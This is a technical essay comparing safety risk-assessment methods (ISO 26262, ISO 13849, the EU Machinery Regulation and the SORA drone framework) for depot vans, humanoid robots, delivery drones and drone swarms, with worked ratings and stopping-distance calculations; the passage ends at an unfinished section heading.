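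A QM rating also covers only malfunctions. The Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment* for low-speed vehicles that use its open-source driving software contains two analyses, one for faults under ISO 26262 and one for performance limits under ISO 21448 (SOTIF). If the truck's detector misses a kneeling motorist because its training images showed only people standing, that miss belongs in the second analysis.

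### Delivery vans in a depot

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) uses the roadworks team's procedure for a parcel depot. A driver leaves a van at the entrance, and the van drives itself between the washing, charging and loading stations. Cameras and laser sensors around the depot track everything that moves, and a central computer sends each van a path ten times a second. Each van has its own radar and camera for emergency braking, and it stops if the radio link fails for more than three seconds.

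The analysts applied four guidewords (loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent) and found eight hazardous events:

- The van's own obstacle detection fails.
- Its brakes fail.
- It accelerates when it should not.
- The radio link fails.
- The radio link works on and off, so new paths arrive late.
- The depot's sensors fail.
- The central computer predicts movements wrongly and sends a bad path.
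- The emergency stop is unavailable.

All eight end in a collision with a pedestrian. Human-driven service vehicles also use the depot, but the list includes no collision with them.

The analysts derived six safety goals and rated each for two speed ranges, below 10 mph (16 km/h) and from 10 to 25 mph (16 to 40 km/h). They also distinguished a depot that restricts where people can walk from one that does not.

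| Safety goal | Slow, restricted | Fast, restricted | Fast, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van detects obstacles independently | QM | QM | ASIL B |
| The brakes work despite any single failure | QM | QM | ASIL B |
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | ASIL A | ASIL A | ASIL C |
| The radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | ASIL A |
| The depot's sensors detect obstacles | QM | ASIL A | ASIL C |
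| An emergency stop is always available | QM | ASIL A | ASIL C |

Pandey and colleagues recommend that operators start with slow vans in restricted areas and move on to the other conditions once they have validated the equipment. This is sensible, but the low ratings depend on the restrictions working. The speed limiter's safety goal is the only one above QM in the first column. No safety goal covers the gates or procedures that keep people out, although much of the difference between the second and third columns depends on them.

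The analysis has no ratings for slow vans among unrestricted pedestrians, the combination closest to a pavement robot. If the lower speed reduced severity from S3 to S2 and changed nothing else, the three ASIL C goals would become ASIL B.

The ratings for the van's own obstacle detection and brakes are also questionable. Pandey and colleagues rate these goals only ASIL B because on-board emergency braking provides some controllability. In ISO 26262, however, controllability is about what people can do. The reasoning is also circular, because emergency braking cannot help if the brakes or the obstacle detection it depends on have failed. Removing one class of controllability credit would raise both goals to ASIL C.

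### How machinery standards rate risk

Most ground robots count as machines in law, not as road vehicles, and machine builders have their own version of this procedure. Its basis is ISO 12100, a standard for machines of every kind. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out essentially the same steps:

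1. Determine the machine's limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse.
2. Identify the hazards and the situations in which they could harm someone.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the injury and its probability.
4. Decide whether the risk needs to be lower.
5. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk, then go back and assess the machine again.

In the last step, the manufacturer takes measures in a set order. It first tries to make the machine inherently safe, for example by making a robot lighter or slower. If that is not enough, it adds protective devices, such as a scanner that stops the robot near people. Warnings and training come last and cover only the risk that remains. ISO 12100 also defines hazards more broadly than ISO 26262 because it does not require a malfunction. A hot surface is a hazard, and so is a robot that can run over someone's foot while working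 as designed.

When a protective device depends on a control system, ISO 13849 determines how reliable that system must be. The result is a required performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Analysts answer three questions, each with only two possible answers:

- Severity: is the injury slight and normally reversible, or serious, which includes death?
- Frequency: are people exposed to the hazard rarely and briefly, or often or for long periods?
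- Possibility of avoidance: can people avoid the harm under some conditions, or hardly ever?

The standard presents this as a branching diagram called the risk graph, but counting levels gives the same result. The rating starts at level a and rises two levels if the injury could be serious, one if exposure is frequent, and one if people can hardly avoid the harm. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. In the fit units that the car standard uses, level c is 1,000 to 3,000 fit, level d is 100 to 1,000, and level e is 10 to 100.

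### One hazard, two ratings

Consider a delivery robot in a hospital that weighs 150 kg, travels at 1.5 metres per second and fails to stop for a person in a corridor. A fall could break the person's hip. That is S2 in ISO 26262 and a serious injury in ISO 13849. The robot spends more than a tenth of its operating time near people, which gives E4 and frequent exposure. The table compares the results for several versions of this hazard and for the motorist in front of the roadworks truck:

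| Case | ISO 26262 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who know the robot and can step aside | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, ASIL A | Level d |
| Patients who cannot step aside | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, ASIL C | Level e |
| The same patients, with a heavier robot that could kill | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, ASIL D | Level e |
| Patients who cannot step aside, but whom the robot meets for only 0.5% of its operating time | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, ASIL A | Level d |
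| Motorist in front of the roadworks truck | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, QM | Level c |

For the patients in the second row, the two methods set nearly the same hardware target, since ASIL C's 100 FIT is the upper end of level e. In other rows they differ. The machinery method puts a broken hip and a death in the same severity class, so the heavier robot gets the same level as the lighter one. ISO 26262 has finer severity classes, but its ratings can also fall much lower. In the ISO 13849 risk graph, a serious injury never starts below level c, even if exposure is rare and people can easily avoid the hazard. Analysts can go down one level if they show that the hazardous event is unlikely. The roadworks truck would then still need level b for obstacle detection, while ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management.

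ASILs and performance levels rate different things, so one should not be converted directly into the other. An ASIL is assigned to a safety goal, such as avoiding collisions with pedestrians, and applies to everything the goal depends on, while a performance level is assigned to one protective function, such as stopping when a scanner detects someone within two metres. The machinery approach makes it easier to keep learned perception out of the safety argument, because the team can use a simple scanner for the protective function.

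### Standards for particular kinds of robot

For some robots, a standard already sets the required performance level. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard's 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition required performance level d for the safety systems of every robot. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. A robot is in Class I if its arm weighs no more than 10 kg, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Class I robots need only level b. All others are in Class II and need level d.

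The chapter on risk assessment has become much shorter. The 2011 edition listed six things the manufacturer had to consider, including maintenance, cleaning, unexpected start-up and people's access to the robot. The 2025 edition replaces the list with a single requirement to carry out a risk assessment according to ISO 12100. It moves the specific requirements for activities such as maintenance into the chapters on design and instructions, and the design chapter is now about three times as long.

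The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". Hartmann and colleagues explain that safety depends on the whole application, because a gentle robot arm can still hurt someone if it is holding a knife. Manufacturers must now also assess cyber threats. The standard does not apply to consumer robots or to service robots that interact with the public.

ISO 13482 fills part of this gap by covering personal care robots, including mobile servants, wearable devices that help people move, and robots that carry people. Memmesheimer and colleagues consider it a candidate standard for robots in public spaces, along with one for commercial floor-cleaning machines. They also describe indirect hazards that conventional analyses can easily miss. For example, a litter-collecting robot might pick up someone's medical supplies or knock over a charcoal grill and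 scatter the embers.

Existing tests for detecting people were designed for conventional sensors. Engineers test driverless industrial trucks with two dark cylinders, one representing a standing person and the other a person lying down. Certain laser scanners must detect a test piece that reflects only 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers. These tests are demanding and informative for a sensor that measures distance, because a scanner that detects a dark cylinder should also detect a dark trouser leg. They are less informative for a learned detector, which may recognise people by their shape, clothing or posture and would not necessarily classify a cylinder as a person.

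### Robots that fall when they lose power

In most machines, a protective stop can cut the power. A robot arm or wheeled cart brakes to a standstill and stays there without further computation. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its software keeps adjusting its joints. If a safety device cuts the power while the robot is walking, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Its safe state is to stand still and keep its balance, which requires power, sensors and working software. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap".

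The Siemens researchers examined how far existing standards could cover such a robot. A Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, picked up and put down small cubes in a workspace of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain (a row of light beams) guarded the open side. If someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sent a stop command to the robot by radio.

For comparison, they used published figures for a conventional emergency stop, in which two switches called contactors disconnect the power:

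| Stage | Conventional machine | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 0.9 fit | Certified parts available |
| Decide to stop | 5.0 fit | Certified parts available |
| Stop the machine | 1.5 fit, using contactors | No established failure rate |
| Total | 7.4 fit, level e | No total |

The last stage is the easiest to certify in an ordinary machine, but in the humanoid it depends on the manufacturer's balancing software and on a computer that is not certified for safety. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim a performance level for the complete system.

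They also calculated how long a stop takes. The light curtain needs 11 milliseconds, the controller's input up to 10, its processing up to 40, and reception on the robot up to 20. The radio message normally takes 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the robot itself takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. They give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which assumes the normal radio delay. However, the system accepts delays of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost, which would bring the total to almost 1.3 seconds.

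The difference affects where the light curtain must stand. ISO 13855 uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so a person covers 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2.0 metres in 1.3 seconds. Both distances are longer than the shorter side of the workspace, and neither includes the robot's movement towards the person.

A legged robot may lose its balance if it stops too abruptly, so a faster stop is not always safer. If one foot is in the air when the stop command arrives, the robot usually has to finish the step first. Engineers therefore have to use the longest stopping time for any point in its stride.

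In the tests reported so far, the researchers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never fell. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the trials were independent and equally difficult, twelve successes would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with the robot falling in about one stop in five. The researchers left measuring a full set of stopping distances at different speeds to a later study.

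### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces the EU's Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, confirmed this date in August 2026. A paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly also confirmed it. Some older documents give 14 January because the original text contained an error. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, lists the corrected dates.

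The Regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. Their risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee as the behaviour evolves after sale. Their control systems must also meet three requirements:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available to the authorities for a year.
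- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

A separate rule covers learning on any machine. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard.

If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, the manufacturer cannot certify it alone. A European Parliament summary lists such safety components, and machines with such systems built in, among six categories that need independent assessment. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), these categories always require a notified body, an organisation authorised to carry out the assessments. When the system is built into a machine, the requirement applies only to the learned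 system.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), in an industry article, points out that the term might cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also models that developers train once and then freeze. The difference matters because most learned perception uses frozen models. In April 2026, the Commission's expert group noted that guidance on AI was still pending, and the guide to the Regulation will not be legally binding.

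Industry associations had cited this uncertainty when they asked to delay the AI provisions by at least 24 months. European trade unions opposed the request, arguing that independent assessment is crucial when AI performs a safety function. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the associations dropped the AI part of their request in early 2026 without giving a reason.

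A machine that uses AI to detect people could have fallen under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. But an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission still has to write them, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards adopted under the AI Act to show that they comply, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

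These rules give manufacturers a reason to keep learned perception out of safety functions. A warehouse robot can use a trained detector to plan smooth routes around people and a certified laser scanner to stop before it hits anyone. The scanner then performs the safety function, and whether the detector is self-evolving matters much less. Ding and colleagues similarly gave their humanoid a laser-based system that stops for obstacles, but they excluded it from the safety argument because they could not establish its performance level or its independence from the rest of the robot.

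## Adapting the risk assessment to drones

A warehouse robot can fall back on a laser scanner that stops it, but a drone in flight cannot simply stop. Even hovering drains its battery, so it must eventually come down somewhere. The people it could hurt are usually not involved in the flight. They are on the ground below or aboard another aircraft.

The danger a drone poses depends heavily on where it flies. A motor failure over a fenced test range may hurt nobody, while the same failure over a busy street could kill someone. Aviation authorities therefore require the operator to assess the flights as well as the machine. The main method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Its current edition is *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024).

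The EU's version of SORA dates from September 2025. According to the *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, operators and national authorities had used the previous edition for nearly four years and wanted fewer ambiguities and simpler procedures. Britain's version, set out in the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, is also based on edition 2.5. In the EU, SORA applies to the "specific" category of operations, which lies between low-risk "open" flights and "certified" ones, where the rules resemble those for crewed aircraft.

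### From the flight plan to the SAIL

The full method is in EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). It starts from fixed targets, which EASA considers no worse than the risk that crewed aviation poses to outsiders:

- On the ground, fewer than one death per million flight hours.
- In the air, fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly keep apart by looking out for one another, or per billion hours where air traffic control separates them.

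One example is a delivery drone that weighs 20 kg, measures 3 metres across and can reach 35 metres per second. It flies out of its pilot's sight over a suburb with just under 5,000 people per square kilometre.

The operator first describes the operation, including the airspace the drone needs. Normal flight stays within an inner volume. If the drone strays into the surrounding contingency volume, the crew must bring it back or land it safely. A drone that strays further should come down in the ground risk buffer, a strip of ground beyond the contingency volume.

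Next comes the intrinsic ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and top speed and on the number of people below. These are the columns for smaller drones:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except those involved | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
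| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

The delivery drone is in class 6. The operator has to base the class on the most crowded part of the flight area and buffer, however briefly the drone is there.

Mitigations can then lower the class. Each point stands for a reduction in risk of roughly 90%:

| Mitigation | Reduction |
|---|---|
| People are under shelter | 1 or 2 |
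| The operator restricts the time and place of flights | 1 or 2 |
| The crew or the drone observes the ground and avoids people | 1 |
| The impact is less deadly, for example because of a parachute | 1 or 2 |

The delivery drone qualifies for a one-point reduction for shelter, which brings its final class to 5. The suburb consists mostly of buildings, and a survey cited by EASA found that people generally spend at most 10% of their time outdoors. Drones under 25 kg are not normally expected to break through a roof, so the operator only has to declare that this one will not. The operator could not claim the reduction for a flight over an outdoor crowd.

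Learned perception could earn a point for ground observation if a camera system detects people and the drone steers around them. EASA asks for "reliable detection of uninvolved people" but sets no detection rate. Since a point means a 90% reduction, the system would have to keep the drone away from about nine people in ten. That is a modest requirement for a detector in good light, but the system has to meet it in the conditions of the actual flights.

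The operator assesses air risk separately. The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft are practically absent, to d, where encounters are most likely. It depends on altitude, air traffic control, nearby airports and whether the area is urban. Limits on where and when the drone flies can lower the class. If the delivery route ends up in class b, the drone needs a basic means of detecting and avoiding other aircraft. Below 500 feet, EASA expects the avoidance manoeuvre to be mostly a rapid descent, which moves the drone away from aircraft but closer to wires and trees.

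The two classes determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL). Each class requires a certain level, and the SAIL is the higher of the two. EASA publishes a grid that gives the same results.

| SAIL | Ground class | Air class | Permitted losses of control | Evidence for the drone's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 or 2 | a | 1 in 10 flight hours | Designer's declaration |
| II | 3 | b | 1 in 100 | Designer's declaration |
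| III | 4 | (none) | 1 in 1,000 | Designer's declaration |
| IV | 5 | c | 1 in 10,000 | Verification report from EASA |
| V | 6 | (none) | 1 in 100,000 | Type certificate from EASA |
| VI | 7 | d | 1 in 1,000,000 | Type certificate from EASA |

EASA states the permitted rates for SAIL IV to VI, and a note on system reliability implies the rate for SAIL III. The rates for SAIL I and II follow the rule in *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document on drones that escape their flight area, which sets the permitted rate at 10 to the power of minus the SAIL number.

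The delivery drone's ground class requires SAIL IV and its air class only SAIL II, so the operation is SAIL IV. Without the point for shelter, it would be SAIL V, and the drone would need a type certificate, as a crewed aircraft does. A parachute that earned one more point would lower the ground class to 4 and the operation to SAIL III. If the air class were c, the parachute would not change the SAIL, because it does not reduce the risk to the occupants of another aircraft.

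### Safety objectives and containment

The SAIL sets how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives. They cover matters such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link, system reliability and bad weather, but none is specifically about perception. Each objective's level of robustness is the lower of two ratings, one for how well the measure works and one for how good the proof is. A well-designed radio link supported only by a declaration therefore counts as low. At SAIL II, six objectives require no proof, ten are low and one is medium. At SAIL IV, thirteen are medium and four are high.

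The operator must also consider people outside the flight area, in case the drone flies away. The area to examine extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For the delivery drone, this distance is 35 m/s × 180 s = 6,300 m. At SAIL IV, the lowest level of containment is enough unless more than 400,000 people may gather outdoors within 1 km. At SAIL II, a drone of this size is more likely to go out of control, so it would need medium containment if the surrounding area had more than 5,000 people per square kilometre.

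A fly-away occurs only if the crew loses control, the drone does not crash at once, containment fails, and the drone crosses the buffer. Data on how often this happens are poor. *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), an industry white paper, reports a consensus among manufacturers and operators that the current assumptions are unrealistic and have no basis in real data. These companies would benefit from looser requirements, but their complaint about missing data is still serious.

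### How many people a crash would hit

The ground risk classes rest on a physical model. Its main quantity is the critical area, the patch of ground where a falling or sliding drone would be expected to kill anyone standing there. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) give 6.5 square metres for the 1-metre column, 65 for the 3-metre column and 650 for the 8-metre column. Multiplying by the number of people per square metre gives the expected number struck:

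65 m² × 5,000 people ÷ 1,000,000 m² = 0.325

A crash at the upper limit of the delivery drone's category would therefore hit about 0.33 people on average, or one person in every three crashes. Each step across or down the main part of the table multiplies this average by ten and adds one to the class.

The 65 square metres come from a drone that glides into the ground and slides. For drones between 1 and 8 metres across, the formula is:

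A = 0.6 × [2r × (glide + slide) + πr²]

Here r is half the drone's width plus 0.3 metres for the radius of a person, or 1.8 metres for the delivery drone. The glide is the distance over which the drone is low enough to hit someone 1.8 metres tall. At the standard impact angle of 35 degrees, this is 2.6 metres. After impact, the drone keeps 65% of its horizontal speed, and friction slows it until its energy falls below 290 joules, the model's limit for a survivable impact. At 20 kg, this takes 1.8 seconds and 21.6 metres. The factor of 0.6 allows for obstacles that stop the slide. The resulting area is about 58 square metres, slightly below the value in the table.

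A multirotor whose motors stop at sufficient height falls more steeply and hardly slides. For impact angles above 60 degrees, EASA allows a second model, which would give a critical area of about 23 square metres for a multirotor of the same size and weight. This still exceeds the 6.5 square metre limit in the column for smaller drones, so the ground risk class stays at 6.

The same arithmetic can check the SAIL. With 90% of people under shelter, a crash hits 0.033 people on average. SAIL IV allows one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours. If every loss of control ends in a crash and everyone hit dies, that gives 3.3 deaths per million flight hours, more than three times the target. The estimated rate equals the target at about 1,500 people per square kilometre, near the middle of the category on a logarithmic scale. SORA compensates by using the most crowded part of the route and assuming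 that most impacts kill, but the margin is smaller near the top of each category than at the bottom.

### SORA beside ISO 26262

| | ISO 26262 | SORA |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Each hazardous event of an item | A whole operation |
| Severity | Four classes of injury | Deaths only; size and speed determine how much ground the drone hits |
| Exposure | How long or how often the situation arises | How many people are below and how often aircraft pass |
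| Controllability | Whether people can avoid the harm | No rating for people on the ground |
| Combination | The sum of three ratings | The higher of two levels |
| Result | An ASIL for each safety goal | One SAIL for the operation |

SORA's severity rating is coarser than ISO 26262's because it counts only deaths. A drone that often broke bones but rarely killed anyone could meet the ground target. SORA's exposure rating is harder to manipulate than ISO 26262's, because the most crowded part of the route determines the ground risk class, however finely the route is divided.

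The lack of a controllability rating makes sense, since few people can dodge something falling from above. A drone assessment would have no equivalent to the roadworks team's QM rating for a motorist who could step aside. The closest counterpart is the requirement to detect and avoid other aircraft, which makes the drone and its crew responsible.

SAIL IV allows one loss of control per 10,000 hours, or 100,000 FIT (failures per billion hours), the unit used in the car industry. The ASIL D target is 10 FIT, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the ASIL D target covers only random hardware faults, while the SAIL rate also includes pilot errors, software errors and bad weather.

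### One event with many causes

EASA defines a loss of control as a situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence" or that no contingency procedure can handle. The definition includes an unplanned emergency shutdown inside the flight area. It applies whether a motor failed, the pilot made a mistake or the camera missed a wire.

SORA has an advantage over ISO 26262 for learned perception. If a detector misses a wire without any fault, SORA counts the resulting crash like any other, while ISO 26262 does not cover it. An operator can also measure the overall rate of losses of control without listing every possible cause. If these losses occur independently and at a constant rate, 30,000 flight hours without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the SAIL IV limit. That is a lot of flying, and the result might not hold for a new version of the trained model.

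The design requirements are narrower. The system reliability objective requires measures against malfunctions and failures, much as ISO 26262 does. In its note on SAIL III, EASA suggests that the drone and its supporting systems should cause only 10% of the permitted losses of control, which it calls a traditional share. That leaves most of the allowance for people, procedures and weather. When a drone interprets its surroundings without a pilot, some mistakes that a pilot would have made become software errors, and it is unclear whether these should count towards the 10% or the rest.

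The physical model also assumes that where the drone comes down is unrelated to where people are standing. This is reasonable for a motor failure, which can happen at any point in the flight, but wrong when a drone mistakes an occupied garden for a clear landing site, because the error itself brings the drone down over a person. Such an event involves one person, about 30 times the 0.033 in the sheltered crash calculation.

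Suppose the delivery drone lands three times an hour and someone is standing on the landing spot in one landing out of a hundred. In 10,000 hours, this happens 300 times. If nothing else went wrong, the detector could miss one of the 300 people and still stay within the SAIL IV limit. If every miss killed someone, there would be one death in 10,000 hours, 100 times the target. To meet the target, the detector could miss only one person in 30,000. A slow landing is less deadly than a fall, so the gap between these two miss rates is smaller in reality, but the designer still can't get a suitable detection requirement from the SAIL alone.

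A commenter on EASA's draft critical-area guidelines objected that a drone might fly into the ground under power, or land normally in the wrong place, and that the affected area could be larger than in the model. EASA partly accepted the comment and clarified its definitions. Such events may also be missing from the statistics, because a flight log can show a stable descent even though the drone's world model was missing a person. The same problem affects camera-guided emergency landings.

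### The hazard table of a drone swarm

SORA covers several drones flying at once, but EASA recommends adapting it for these operations and looking for failures that could affect all the drones together. Learned perception could clearly cause such a failure, because drones that run the same model may all misread the same glare. SORA leaves the risk of two drones colliding to a future edition.

Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, analysed a swarm that searches for missing people in a sparsely populated area, out of the pilot's sight. They assumed SAIL IV and set these targets:

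| Hazard | Severity | Maximum rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Several drones collide with each other or the ground | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| One drone crashes out of control | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| The swarm fails to detect the person it is looking for | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| The command link fails | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Someone takes control without authorisation | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

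SAIL IV is plausible. EASA uses "sparsely populated" to mean under 500 people per square kilometre. At that density, a drone in the 3-metre column of the ground risk table has ground risk class 5, which gives SAIL IV if the operator claims no mitigation and the air risk class is no higher than c.

The study's target for a single crash does not follow from SAIL IV, which allows one loss of control in 10,000 hours, a limit 1,000 times looser. Giacomossi and colleagues adopt civil aviation's severity targets because, they reason, SAIL IV requires compliance with airworthiness standards. They add that a drone out of control could enter other airspace or hit other drones in the swarm. These are reasons for caution, but SORA's containment requirements already address the risk of a drone entering other airspace. SORA's target of one mid-air collision in 10 million hours applies to collisions with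 crewed aircraft, and only a small share of drone crashes would cause one.

The stricter target makes the design much harder. The swarm has a runtime monitor that watches for faults and can override the flight software. Giacomossi and colleagues assume that the flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's hardware fails undetected once in 100 million hours. They calculate that the monitor must catch more than 99.91% of the flight computer's failures. If the target were one crash in 100,000 hours, a tenth of the SAIL IV allowance, the monitor would need to catch only about 90%. The system is still a concept, and they leave building and flight-testing it to later work.

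The hazard table names perception only as a failure to find the missing person. The study treats this failure as harm to the mission and so rates it as minor, although it could be fatal for that person. The study also treats the obstacle-detection software as untrusted, and the monitor is supposed to limit its effects. But the three sets of rules that the study writes out for the monitor check the motors and battery, the satellite positioning and the radio link. A drone could pass all these checks while flying towards a tree that its detector has missed.

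### The proposed US rule

The United States is preparing its own rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal covers flights up to 400 feet above the ground by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), including their load (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, 2025). It includes requirements for both aircraft manufacturing and operations, according to *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025) by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

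The most disputed part concerns collisions with crewed aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, so a drone can avoid them without recognising them in a camera image. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would sometimes have to give way to drones. Exceptions would include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and those flying in the airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas. This would make drones less dependent on perception, but the pilot of a light aircraft would have to spot a small drone in time to avoid it. SORA instead requires the drone's operator to provide a means of avoiding other aircraft in every air risk class except ARC-a.

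In January 2026, the FAA reopened the proposal for comments on this question (*Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*). A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. On 10 July 2026, the final rule went to the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Ryan reports that it was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline for publishing it.

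## Choosing worst-case assumptions

When a hazard analysis begins, engineers don't know exactly how hard a falling drone will hit the ground, or how close a robot will be to a pedestrian when it detects them. They often fill such gaps with pessimistic assumptions, and may also need assumptions about who is present, whether anyone can intervene and whether a safeguard works.

SORA counts people in the most crowded part of the flight area. It bases its standard crash model on a fixed-wing aircraft because, according to EASA, that kind of crash affects a larger area than others. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) gives credit for safeguards such as parachutes in a separate step, so a reviewer can see how much the result depends on them. UK CAA's *Determining Population Density* (2026) gives a nominal value of 0.5 people per square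 kilometre even for ground that the operator has closed to the public.

For a driverless ground vehicle, analysts usually assume controllability class C3, meaning that people can't be relied on to intervene and prevent harm. In STPA, analysts look for unsafe commands instead of failed parts, and start by assuming that an unsafe command leads to harm.

### Conceivable, credible and typical cases

People use "worst case" to mean two things. The worst conceivable case is the worst outcome anyone can describe, however unlikely. The worst credible case is the worst outcome a reasonable engineer would expect at some point while the machines are in service. Both differ from the typical case, which is what usually happens.

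SORA's worst-case assumptions are meant to be credible. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) treats a drone as harmless if its "worst credible case" has negligible or minor consequences. EASA's draft *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* (2023) uses the same term to justify calculating a multirotor's impact at terminal velocity, the highest speed it can reach in an unpowered fall.

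For a robot that carries parcels across a yard, a typical case is detecting a worker 10 metres ahead. A worst credible case is a worker in dark clothing stepping out from behind a van 5 metres ahead. The worst conceivable case is someone falling off a loading dock directly in front of the robot. No moving robot could stop in time, so an analyst who assumes the worst conceivable case would have to conclude that the robot should not move.

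For a drone, the number of people below varies just as widely. EASA's *Guidelines on static population density data* (2025) list estimates for Europe's industrial and commercial areas in the daytime, using the busiest month for each location. The table applies them to a drone in SORA's 3-metre column, with low air risk and no mitigations:

| Case | People per km² | Ground risk class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
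| Typical (median) | 385 | 5 | IV |
| Exceeded in 10% of areas | 4,127 | 6 | V |
| Exceeded in 5% of areas | 6,436 | 7 | VI |
| Highest anywhere in the EU | 59,874 | 8 | Outside SORA |

EASA regards the highest values as corner cases and lets each country choose the figure its map shows. Either of the two middle rows could count as a worst credible case, but SAIL VI permits only a tenth as many losses of control as SAIL V. Without a numerical definition of "credible", there is little basis for choosing between the two rows.

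### The stopping-distance budget

A robot needs room to react and room to brake. If it travels at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes with deceleration a, it stops after a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Solving for v gives the highest speed at which the robot can stop within a distance d:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

A robot that detects a person at 10 metres, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² can stop before reaching them if its speed is at most √(2.25 + 60) − 1.5, or about 6.4 m/s. If it detects the person only at 5 metres, the limit falls to about 4.2 m/s.

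Late detection has severe consequences. A robot travelling at 6.4 m/s that first detects a person at 5 metres covers 3.2 metres before it starts to brake. It brakes over the remaining 1.8 metres and hits the person at about 5.5 m/s, having lost only 14% of its speed.

Engineers can measure reaction time and braking on a test track. The detection range looks like the same sort of number, but for learned perception it is a distribution. The same detector might report one pedestrian at 15 metres and another, crouching in the rain, at 4. A specification of "10 metres" could mean the average, the result in good light or a distance that the detector almost always achieves. Suppose that tests produced these invented results:

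| Distance by which the detector has reported the person | Share of approaches | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 50% | 6.4 m/s |
| 7 m | 95% | 5.2 m/s |
| 5 m | 99% | 4.2 m/s |
| 2 m | 99.9% | 2.3 m/s |

At 6.4 m/s, the robot would be going too fast in half of its encounters. At 4.2 m/s, it would be too fast in one encounter out of a hundred, which is twice a day if it meets 200 people a day. Most of those people would step aside, but the design would then depend on them doing so. None of the speeds in the table would protect a person the detector never reports.

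The formula also assumes that the person stands still. The robot takes 2.6 seconds to stop from 6.4 m/s. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 4.2 metres in that time, a large part of the 10 metres available.

### Checking the depot's timeout

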